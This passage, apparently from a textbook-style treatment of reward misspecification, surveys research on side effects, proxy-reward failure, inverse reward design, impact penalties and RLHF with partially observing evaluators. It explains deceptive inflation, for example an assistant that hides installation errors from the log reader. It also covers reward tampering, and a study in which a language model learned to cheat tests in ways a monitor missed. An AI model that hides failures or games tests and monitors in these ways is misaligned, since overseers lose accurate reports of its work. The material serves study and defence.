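Similar omissions occur in machines that people already use. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects examples of side effects, which are undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur alongside the intended ones. Not all of these machines learned by reinforcement, but each had an objective that served the same role as a written reward. Sorting the examples by what was missing involves some guesswork, because we have to infer the omission from the machine's behavior.

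Some cars with automatic lane-keeping swerved left and right several times to determine their position, which could startle the driver. The cars were doing their task, but their objective apparently left out the driver's alarm. More information about the road would not have stopped the swerving.

In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Removing dust was a good objective, but the robot's state lacked a feature that distinguished her hair from dust. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this problem emerged only after the product was in use in Asia. Self-driving cars in Boston had a related problem when seagulls stood in the road and would not move. The cars had instructions not to hit obstacles, which matched their passengers' wishes, but lacked the information that a bird will move if a car edges towards it. Engineers later added this information.

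A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and carried on cleaning, which smeared them around the house. Both its state and its objective were probably incomplete. It seems to have treated the faeces like any other dirt, and nothing in its objective discouraged it from spreading them. To avoid them, it would have needed both a sensor that could detect faeces and a penalty for spreading them. With only the penalty, it would have been like the robot that cannot see the vase, unable to detect what it was penalised for hitting.

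An agent can also observe an effect without any sign that the effect is bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees the scratch it has made on a wall. A pattern in an agent's mistakes can help show whether they come from a missing feature. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, tested this on a simulated agent that was supposed to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour, and that acted at random 10 per cent of the time. From 100 decisions, their method assigned a 70 per cent probability to the correct explanation, that the agent observed an object's position but not its colour. It overestimated the rate of random actions, at 40 per cent. The method also needs an observer who knows every relevant feature, the best policy and which decisions were errors, so it cannot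 identify features that the observer has missed too.

The belief states in the previous section do not help when the model lacks a feature, because an agent can assign probabilities only to states in its model. Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020) illustrate this in *Domain Concretization from Examples* with a robot that delivers objects from a 3D printer. Its model has no variable for temperature, so it hands over a hot object straight away. When a person demonstrates the task by applying coolant first, that step appears unnecessary under the robot's model.

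Sharma and colleagues reason that if a rational teacher's demonstration looks less efficient than the robot's best plan, the robot's model must be incomplete. Their algorithm then looks for the smallest addition to the model that would make the demonstration optimal. If an owner walks four steps where two would do, a robot whose model omits the vase can likewise infer that something is missing. But a demonstration that is optimal under the robot's model does not prove that the model is complete, since the missing feature may not have mattered on that occasion.

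### How far an omitted attribute can fall

The vase can break only once, so the damage stops at 5. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked how much harm an incomplete reward can do if an agent optimises it indefinitely. In their model, a person's utility U increases with each of L attributes of the world. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, restricts which states s are possible. C also increases with each attribute, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. A robot receives a fixed proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot raises this proxy as far as the resource limit allows.

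Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, lowering it slightly would free resources that the robot could spend on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a content recommender affects four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at 6.78 each. Utility starts at 17.6. As the recommender moves resources into revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It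 then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. Anyone who checked only the early results would see the proxy and utility improve together. In their own calculation, utility ended below its starting level for every pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which roughly means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or brings utility below u. If this holds, then for any u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the minimum possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without the compactness condition, this outcome is not guaranteed.

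The harm from leaving an attribute out of the reward depends on the person's utility function. Suppose a robot controls two attributes, x and y, with x + y ≤ 10, and its proxy reward is x alone. If utility is x + y, the person gains as much from x as they lose from y, so leaving out y does no harm. Now suppose utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, so that each attribute matters more as it shrinks. An even split gives a utility of about −0.01. If the robot lowers y to −5 to raise x, utility falls to about −148, and at y = −10 it is about −22,000.

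The theorem assumes that an omitted attribute can keep getting worse, that worsening it keeps freeing something the robot can use, and that the robot optimises fully while nobody changes the proxy. Few real tasks meet all these conditions. The first theorem is more widely useful because it shows which way an omitted attribute will move when it competes with the rewarded ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can get steady improvement by revising the proxy at regular intervals to include the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the proxy. But the person has to observe the whole state, which is impossible when they see less than the agent.

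### Better agents and worse results

Real agents do not optimise fully, so it is useful to know what happens as they get better at it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on the nine hand-built proxy rewards mentioned earlier and scored each agent on a separate true reward. The environments were the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, insulin treatment for Type 1 diabetes, and an epidemic, the last using data from Austin, Texas.

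They sorted the proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy has the right components in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing in only part of the environment, such as highways but not local streets. The table shows how the true reward changed as agents became more capable, mainly through larger neural networks.

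| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
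| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls cars that have to join a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the other traffic, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting in one more slows all 21 to 25. The average speed is 25 if the car merges and 28.6 if it stays parked, but if it stays parked its passengers never get to work. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. The behaviour changes abruptly at some level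 of capability and the true reward drops sharply, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

Pan and colleagues also varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Longer training eventually lowered the true reward on a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, even though that proxy had done no harm when they compared network sizes. In the traffic simulator, more precise control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.

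In their experiment on observations, Pan and colleagues improved the state but left the reward function unchanged. The agent, in an epidemic simulator, saw test results rather than true infection numbers and decided whether to tighten or relax social distancing. Its proxy reward counted infections and the severity of restrictions but ignored political cost. When they increased the rate of random testing, the agent earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward. They did not isolate the reason, but larger networks in the same simulator imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. These early restrictions kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but were politically costly. Better information may have helped the agent act early in the same way.

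A proxy can fail like this even when it usually agrees with the true reward. The two were positively correlated in most of these cases, both early in training and at the end. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Their detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 45 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the detector and the task. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

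Five failures out of nine don't establish a general rate, since the researchers wrote both the proxies and the true rewards. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which cost more than was saved on emergency care. This counts as a failure only for a patient who cares more about the cost than the risk.

### Inferring what the designer meant

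One possible remedy is for the agent to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer tends to choose a written reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If a designer's true reward is w, the probability that they write the reward w̃ is proportional to

exp(k × V),

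where V is the value, by w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The number k expresses how reliable the designer is. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the probability of each possible true reward.

In the vase example, suppose the designer is equally likely to want a penalty of 5 for a broken vase or not to care, and could write either reward. The designer writes the one without the penalty. If the training room had no vase, both rewards would have produced the same path, so the robot can't tell from this choice what the designer wants, and the probabilities stay at one half. When the robot later meets a vase, it plans for the worst case and takes the long path, because the short one might be worth only 3.6.

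If the training room did contain a vase, then with k = 1 a designer who cares about the vase would leave out the charge only 5 per cent of the time, because doing so gives 3.6 instead of 6.56. A designer who does not care would leave it out 82 per cent of the time. The probability that the designer cares therefore falls from 50 to about 6 per cent, and a robot that maximises its average reward will break the vase, though one that guards against every remaining possibility might still go around it. The method has treated the designer's oversight as evidence that the designer does not care about the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) object in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is correct for the training environment.

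Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. Apart from the target, the training maps contained only dirt and grass, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case largely avoided the lava when its state included an indicator for it. The drawback is that such a robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable such as a pot of gold.

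In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator and received 50 raw measurements of each cell. The method still worked well when the reward was a direct function of these measurements, because lava produced unfamiliar readings. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target, and the label didn't show that the readings were unfamiliar.

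Likewise, if the state omits the vase, a room with a vase looks just like the training room, and the robot has nothing to be uncertain about. The state may also contain the information in a form the reward can't use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would express the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows a wider range of true rewards, but still writes the proxy as a weighted sum of features specified or learned beforehand.

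### Penalising side effects

Another remedy is to discourage the agent from disturbing its surroundings at all. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

r(s, a) − β × d(s′, b),

where s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s′ departs from b, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They define d as the average loss of reachability,

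d(s′, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s′, x), 0),

where the sum covers all |S| states x. In the simplest version, R(b, x) is the probability that the agent can ever get from b to x if it tries.

A poor choice of baseline can cause unwanted behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may interfere with changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes the dish off the belt because the customer eating the sushi would be irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. In another test, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, including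 the later effects of each.

This penalty protects the vase on the short path without any mention of vases in the reward. The vase is intact in about half of all states. Once the vase is broken, the robot can't reach any of those states, so d is about ½. The penalty lowers the short path's return by 0.9 × β/2, so the robot takes the long path when β is above about 3.4.

If the state omits the vase, however, the robot can reach the same positions before and after breaking it, so d is zero and the robot will not take the detour, whatever the value of β. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that several penalties of this kind assume the agent's state is detailed enough to measure the disturbance. Adding more features does not fully solve the problem. If the state recorded whether a breadcrumb on the floor was whole or crushed, stepping on the crumb would also put half of all states out of reach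 and incur the same penalty as breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, but then someone has to supply the preferences that were missing from the reward.

In their grid experiments, agents trained with this measure and baseline avoided the bad behaviour being tested. But the researchers chose β for each task by the agent's score on a hidden performance function representing the designer's true preferences. A designer who could compute that function would not need the penalty. The calculation also compares all pairs of states, which is impractical outside small grids. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) likewise concludes that the baseline, the measure and the penalty's strength are each hard to choose in practice.

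When an agent's state cannot represent a side effect, a person can sometimes prevent the damage by rearranging the environment while the agent goes on optimising its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. For example, putting a vase on a shelf would protect it even from a robot that cannot see it, as long as the owner realises that the vase is in the way.

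## When the evaluator sees less than the agent

The evaluator, meaning the person, program or model whose judgement becomes the reward, can lack information just as the agent can. If the evaluator sees only part of the state, the agent can raise its reward by changing how that part looks, whether or not the rest improves.

In a 2017 post for OpenAI, Amodei, Christiano and Ray described a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. People watched videos of the hand and gave feedback. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it was holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts this case and also mentions a grid world where a simulated overseer could not tell whether the agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to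 approach the ghost.

### How good the behaviour looks

The robot hand learned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now widely use to train chatbots. Evaluators compare pairs of behaviour samples, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent learns to score well on the reward model. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an agent learns from this process when the evaluators see only part of its behaviour.

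In this model, the agent sees the full state. An episode is a sequence of states s with a return G(s). The evaluator receives a sequence of observations o and forms a belief B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each state sequence that could have produced the observations. The evaluator judges o by its average return under this belief, Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all state sequences. The larger the difference between the averages of two observation sequences, the more likely the evaluator is to prefer the sequence with the higher average.

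Standard RLHF takes no account of this belief and treats each choice as a comparison of what actually happened. If a state always produces the same observation, then with enough comparisons the reward model learns the observation return,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

up to an added constant. Here O(s) is the sequence of observations that s produces. The agent therefore learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

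Limited sight does not cause a problem by itself. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the agent was following, and reasoned perfectly about it, the average observation return would equal the average true return. This would hold even for an evaluator who saw nothing, since they could calculate the policy's value. Real evaluators do not know the policy, so they have to guess from their observations what actually happened.

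### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can misjudge a sequence in either direction. The overestimate E⁺(s) is G_obs(s) − G(s) when that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimate E⁻(s) is G(s) − G_obs(s) when that is positive and zero otherwise. Let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the averages of these errors over the sequences that a policy π produces, J(π) its true value, and J_obs(π) its apparent value, the average observation return. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing π with a reference policy π_ref:

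- Deceptive inflation: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- Overjustification: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the reference policy, and the evaluator overestimates it by more than it overestimates the reference. A policy shows overjustification when the evaluator underestimates it less than the reference but its true return is lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The adviser learns more about the work, but the meeting is less useful.

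Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy π* is optimal by true value but not by apparent value, and a policy π_obs is optimal by apparent value but not by true value, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

This follows from the definitions, because a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals E⁺(π) − E⁻(π). Switching from π* to π_obs raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so it must increase this difference, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with the higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower true value is overjustification. The theorem gives no minimum size for either failure, and it does not apply when the policy that looks best is also truly optimal.

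### An assistant and its log

Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. Installing the graphics drivers earns a reward of 1. The assistant can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Success earns another 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but then a failure subtracts 6, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

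A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when they see this log. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the suspicion is 0.5. The evaluator then values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An assistant that suppresses errors produces this log half the time and a visible success worth 11 the other half, so its apparent value is 4.5. Its true value is 3, because its hidden failures are worth −5, not the −2 that the evaluator assigns to the log.

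| Chance of success | Suspicion | After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Try, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Try, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Try, showing errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
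| 0.1 | 0.9 | Try, hiding errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

When success is as likely as failure, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. If the suspicion were above 5/6, RLHF would teach the assistant to show them. Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, and the assistant's behaviour changed exactly at the predicted level.

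When success is unlikely, the assistant should stop, but stopping looks like a hidden failure to a suspicious evaluator. The assistant instead makes an attempt that will probably fail and leaves the error message visible to prove that it isn't hiding one, which is called overjustification. A less suspicious evaluator would not help, because the assistant would then hide its errors. Stopping never looks best at any level of suspicion, because an attempt with its errors hidden either visibly succeeds or leaves the same log as stopping.

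In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no message, so the evaluator must decide how much to trust silence. If the evaluator trusts it, the assistant skips the installation and gets credit anyway. If the evaluator distrusts it, the assistant prints a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to read. When the installation has a 50% chance of success and the long log carries a penalty of 1, the assistant switches between these strategies at a trust level of 0.3. The best policy is to attempt the installation with ordinary logging, but the assistant doesn't do this on either side of the threshold.

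### When feedback still determines the return

RLHF can do better if it takes the evaluator's belief into account. Lang and colleagues prove how much it could learn if it knew the belief exactly and had unlimited comparisons. A return function G̃ predicts the same choices as the true one if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. It must be the return of some reward function on states, and its average under the evaluator's belief must be zero for every sequence of observations. If only G′ = 0 satisfies both, the feedback determines the return up to a constant, and therefore determines the optimal policies. Otherwise some ambiguity remains that no amount of feedback can remove.

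The CUDA example is ambiguous. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and has a return of 11 either way. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. A return function that gives 31 to success with errors suppressed and −9 to success with errors shown has the same average, so it predicts the same choices by the evaluator. An assistant trained on it would hide its errors, even though the training process had modelled the evaluator's belief correctly.

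In the example with silent successes, the feedback determines the return. The only two sequences the evaluator confuses are installing the second package silently and stopping after the first. Because rewards add up over states, the return from stopping after the first package equals the return from failing after it, plus the return from stopping at once, minus the return from failing at once. The evaluator can recognise all three from the log, so the feedback determines the return from stopping after the first package. The average judgement of the ambiguous log then determines the return from a silent success.

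Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that was given the evaluator's belief, using four settings of these two examples. The standard version never found the optimal policy, while the belief-aware version found it in three settings. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted remaining ambiguity there. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. When there is ambiguity, knowing the belief may not help. In one of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the belief would.

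### From state sequences to features

An evaluator cannot realistically hold a probability for every possible sequence of states, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, the high-level properties that people care about, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. To get the true return, multiply the strength of each feature by its value to the evaluator and add up the results. The evaluator's judgement is the same sum, calculated with the strengths they believe the features have. If designers know what the evaluator believes, they can train the agent as if the approval were for the behaviour the evaluator thought they saw.

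Suppose a grasp is worth 10 and having the hand near the ball is worth 1. An evaluator who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp gives it 11, and standard RLHF learns that hovering is worth 11. A process that accounts for the mistake learns only that a grasp and nearness are worth 11 together. If the evaluator also gives 1 to a clip where the hand is near the ball but clearly not holding it, the process can infer that the grasp is worth 10. But if every clip looks like a grasp, it cannot separate the two values.

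Lang and Forré prove the general version of this. The feedback determines the return if weighted sums of the evaluator's believed feature strengths, across all the observations, can produce every combination of features that the environment allows.

Nobody has a list of an evaluator's features, so Lang and Forré don't require the belief model to be exact. A substitute model is good enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and if the beliefs it describes are varied enough in the same sense. They propose building such substitutes from the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, so we don't yet know whether those representations match human beliefs closely enough.

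### Changing the reward process

Lang and colleagues assume that the agent cannot directly change how the evaluator sees or scores a state. But sensors, computers and evaluators are part of the world, so an agent's actions may affect them. Tom Everitt and colleagues modelled such cases in 2017 as corrupted reward. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward that may differ from it, and the agent receives only the observed one. To the agent, a faulty sensor that reports 10 in a worthless state looks the same as a working sensor in a state worth 10. The agent cannot tell these apart by gathering more experience of the same kind, so it needs another source of information.

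Reward tampering occurs when an agent raises its reward by changing the process that computes or reports it. Everitt and colleagues distinguished two forms in a 2021 paper. An agent can change the reward function, so that the same situation earns a different reward, or it can change the function's input, so that an unchanged function receives a false description of the situation. Blocking a camera that the reward depends on would be an example of the second form.

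Two grid worlds illustrate the difference. In Rocks and Diamonds, from the 2021 paper, a diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step and a rock earns −1, but the agent can press a switch that alters the reward function, changing the observed reward for a rock to 10. In Tomato Watering, from the safety gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, the agent earns reward for watered tomatoes and can step into a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The bucket leaves the reward function unchanged but gives it false input.

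An agent would have no reason to press the switch if it judged its plans by the current reward function. Over ten steps, a rock in the goal area would earn 100 after the switch, but the current function values it at −10 and a diamond at 10. The same approach would not stop the agent from using the bucket, because the current function gives a high score to a field that looks watered. To prevent that, the agent would also have to evaluate the plan on an accurate description of the field.

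### Screening each experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method, MCVL. It works with learners that store their experiences and train on samples from the store. MCVL decides whether to admit each new experience:

1. A reward model predicts the reward. If the observed reward is close to the prediction, MCVL stores the experience without further checks.
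2. Otherwise, MCVL makes two copies of the learner and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both resulting policies in a simulation and scores them with the current reward model and the current estimates of future value.
4. If the policy trained with the new experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience and restarts the episode.

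MCVL needs initial data free of reward hacking, from which the reward model learns what normal progress looks like. In one test environment, the agent should move a box up, but a faulty cell gives a reward of 5, which the agent can keep collecting only by moving the box down. A copy of the agent trained on an experience with this reward goes back to the faulty cell. The current reward model scores that behaviour lower than moving the box up, so MCVL rejects the experience.

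The copies need enough training for their behaviour to diverge. They trained for 500 steps in this environment and for at least 5,000 in the other grid worlds. Comparing the policies before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking, because one step barely changes the policy, and by the time the policy does change, the learner's own estimates already favour the hack.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. One robot, an arm meant to reach for targets, received a bonus of 50 for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 steps. The other two robots received bonuses from simulated sensor faults while running. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards, but in all seven tasks MCVL performed about as well as a learner that received the true reward. Training the robots with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long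 as usual.

A simpler method did nearly as well, however. The researchers trained a reward model on the initial data, froze it and used its predictions in place of the observed reward, with no screening. This method matched the learner with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed most clearly in Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut incurs a penalty only if a supervisor is present, although the designer always objects to it. Nine of its ten runs there did worse than the worst run with the true reward. It also fell short in Tomato Watering, but that comparison was unfair because only MCVL used a simulation that tracked the true state of the tomatoes, and MCVL did not avoid the bucket without it.

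If MCVL's score for a policy is always within ε of the true value, MCVL is guaranteed to reject any experience whose inclusion would lower the true value by more than 2ε, and never to reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. But ε can be large. With γ = 0.95 and simulations of 30 steps, as in most of the grid worlds, a reward model that is wrong by up to 0.1 per step can make the score wrong by about 1.6, before counting errors in the estimates of future value. The guarantee also covers only one experience at a time, so small losses could build up.

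The scores became less reliable when the environment differed from the initial data. Rejections were less consistent when Absent Supervisor showed ten supervisors instead of one, although this changed only the grid's appearance. MCVL can detect a departure from the rewards it learned earlier, but not a mistake in those rewards. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward model had already learned to value the targets, MCVL would not stop the boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon.

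### Penalising the hacks a monitor detects

Developers can also use a monitor, a program that flags suspicious behaviour, and subtract a penalty from the reward for each response it flags. The monitor then becomes part of the evaluator, and behaviour it misses can still earn reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A small language model earns 1 for naming the colour of a banana, plus 0.1 for each needless emphatic word, such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". With a large enough penalty, "A banana is indeed yellow" earns the most, and the model learned to give answers like this.

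The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers into a target value and return its solution along with the code that tested it. It earned full reward if its solution passed its own version of the test, so it could also earn that reward by tampering with the test or the problem. The monitor detected one kind of tampering and missed the others. At the start, the model cheated in 4.7 per cent of its attempts. Without a penalty, it learned to cheat in most attempts, using the kind of tampering the monitor could detect.

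With the penalty, the detectable cheating disappeared, but the model cheated without being detected in about 26 per cent of its attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Developers who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the problem was solved. When Ward and colleagues chose the best run using only the information such developers would have, that run cheated in 28 per cent of its attempts.

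The researchers' own method, GRAFT, uses the monitor without letting it affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding the monitor. They add two groups of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete after training. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only the removable group. Otherwise, it changes both. Deleting the removable group should then remove much of the cheating.

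Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of its attempts. Afterwards it cheated in 1.6 per cent, and in a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. When both groups learned from every attempt, deleting one of them still left a cheating rate of about 22 per cent, so the separation accounted for most of the reduction. Undetected kinds of cheating never spread in this experiment, probably because the detectable kind already earned full reward and other kinds could not earn more.

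In six smaller tasks, including the one with the banana, GRAFT reduced hacking more than penalties did. Discarding flagged attempts also left in place the hacks that the monitor missed. In the MCVL results, by contrast, discarding worked better than punishing, but MCVL could detect the hacks in its test environments.

GRAFT does not always work. Models often solved fewer tasks with it than with penalty training, partly because deleting neurons can also remove useful skills. In a sorting task, the model learned to cheat on every prompt, which left no honest attempts to learn from. In an addition task, when the hacks that the monitor detected were swapped with those it missed, the hacking rate was still about 60 per cent after the deletion. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties were known to fail, and their monitors in these experiments followed simple rules, so the results do not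 show how often penalties fail in ordinary training.

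## How discounting changes which strategy is best

The designer's choice of discount factor γ can alone change which strategy scores best, even if the agent can see everything it needs, its written reward matches the intended one, and its evaluator misses nothing. With the same rewards, the vacuum cleaner in the first section docked at γ = 0.5 and spread dust forever at γ = 0.9.

### Three meanings of γ

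γ can be read as discounting delayed reward at an interest rate ρ per step, where γ = 1 / (1 + ρ). A γ of 0.99 corresponds to interest of about 1 per cent per step. Because the discount applies per step, an agent that acts ten times a second discounts future reward ten times as fast in real time as one that acts once a second with the same γ.

γ can also be the probability that the episode continues. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, mention the assumption that an agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. It then survives t steps with probability γᵗ, so its average total reward, with no discounting at all, equals the usual discounted return. If episodes really do end at random and the designer discounts as well, the two factors multiply. A survival probability of 0.99 and a discount factor of 0.99 together weight the future as if γ were 0.98.

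In the third reading, γ is a way to make learning easier. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that in some applications γ serves only to reduce the variance of estimates or to make an algorithm converge. A sum over a long future contains more random events, so estimates of it are noisier. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), agents trained with TD3, a standard method, performed worse once γ exceeded 0.99, even though the task had a fixed time limit.

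These readings can give very different values of γ. Suppose a cleaning robot acts once a second and its shifts last an hour on average. As a survival probability, γ should be 1 − 1/3,600, or about 0.9997. If γ instead reflects an owner who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, it should be less than two billionths below 1. But if training becomes unreliable when γ is above 0.99, the designer will choose 0.99. A reward ten minutes away then has a weight of 0.002, compared with 0.85 under the survival reading. The robot would neglect such rewards even though its owner hardly discounts a ten-minute delay.

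### Effective horizon and half-life

The effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half, which is ln 0.5 / ln γ steps.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 0.90 |

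Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, and together they carry more than a third of the total weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 200 that is 50 steps away is worth slightly more than a reward of 1 now.

A small change in γ can sharply change an agent's behaviour. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that counts only reward with one that also values information. In two tasks where an agent should gather several observations before committing, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the planner that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other. Most of the change came between 0.95 and 0.99. In the Tiger problem, both planners succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every γ tested.

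### Collect or finish

A longer horizon helped in that experiment, but it can also keep an agent from finishing its task. Suppose an agent can either collect a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, or travel for 10 steps without reward and then receive a prize of 50, which ends the episode. The designer wants the agent to reach the prize.

Collecting forever returns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ). Going straight to the prize returns 50γ¹⁰.

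| γ | Collect forever | Go to the prize | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.05 | Collect |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 5.37 | Prize |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 17.43 | Prize |
| 0.97 | 33.33 | 36.87 | Prize |
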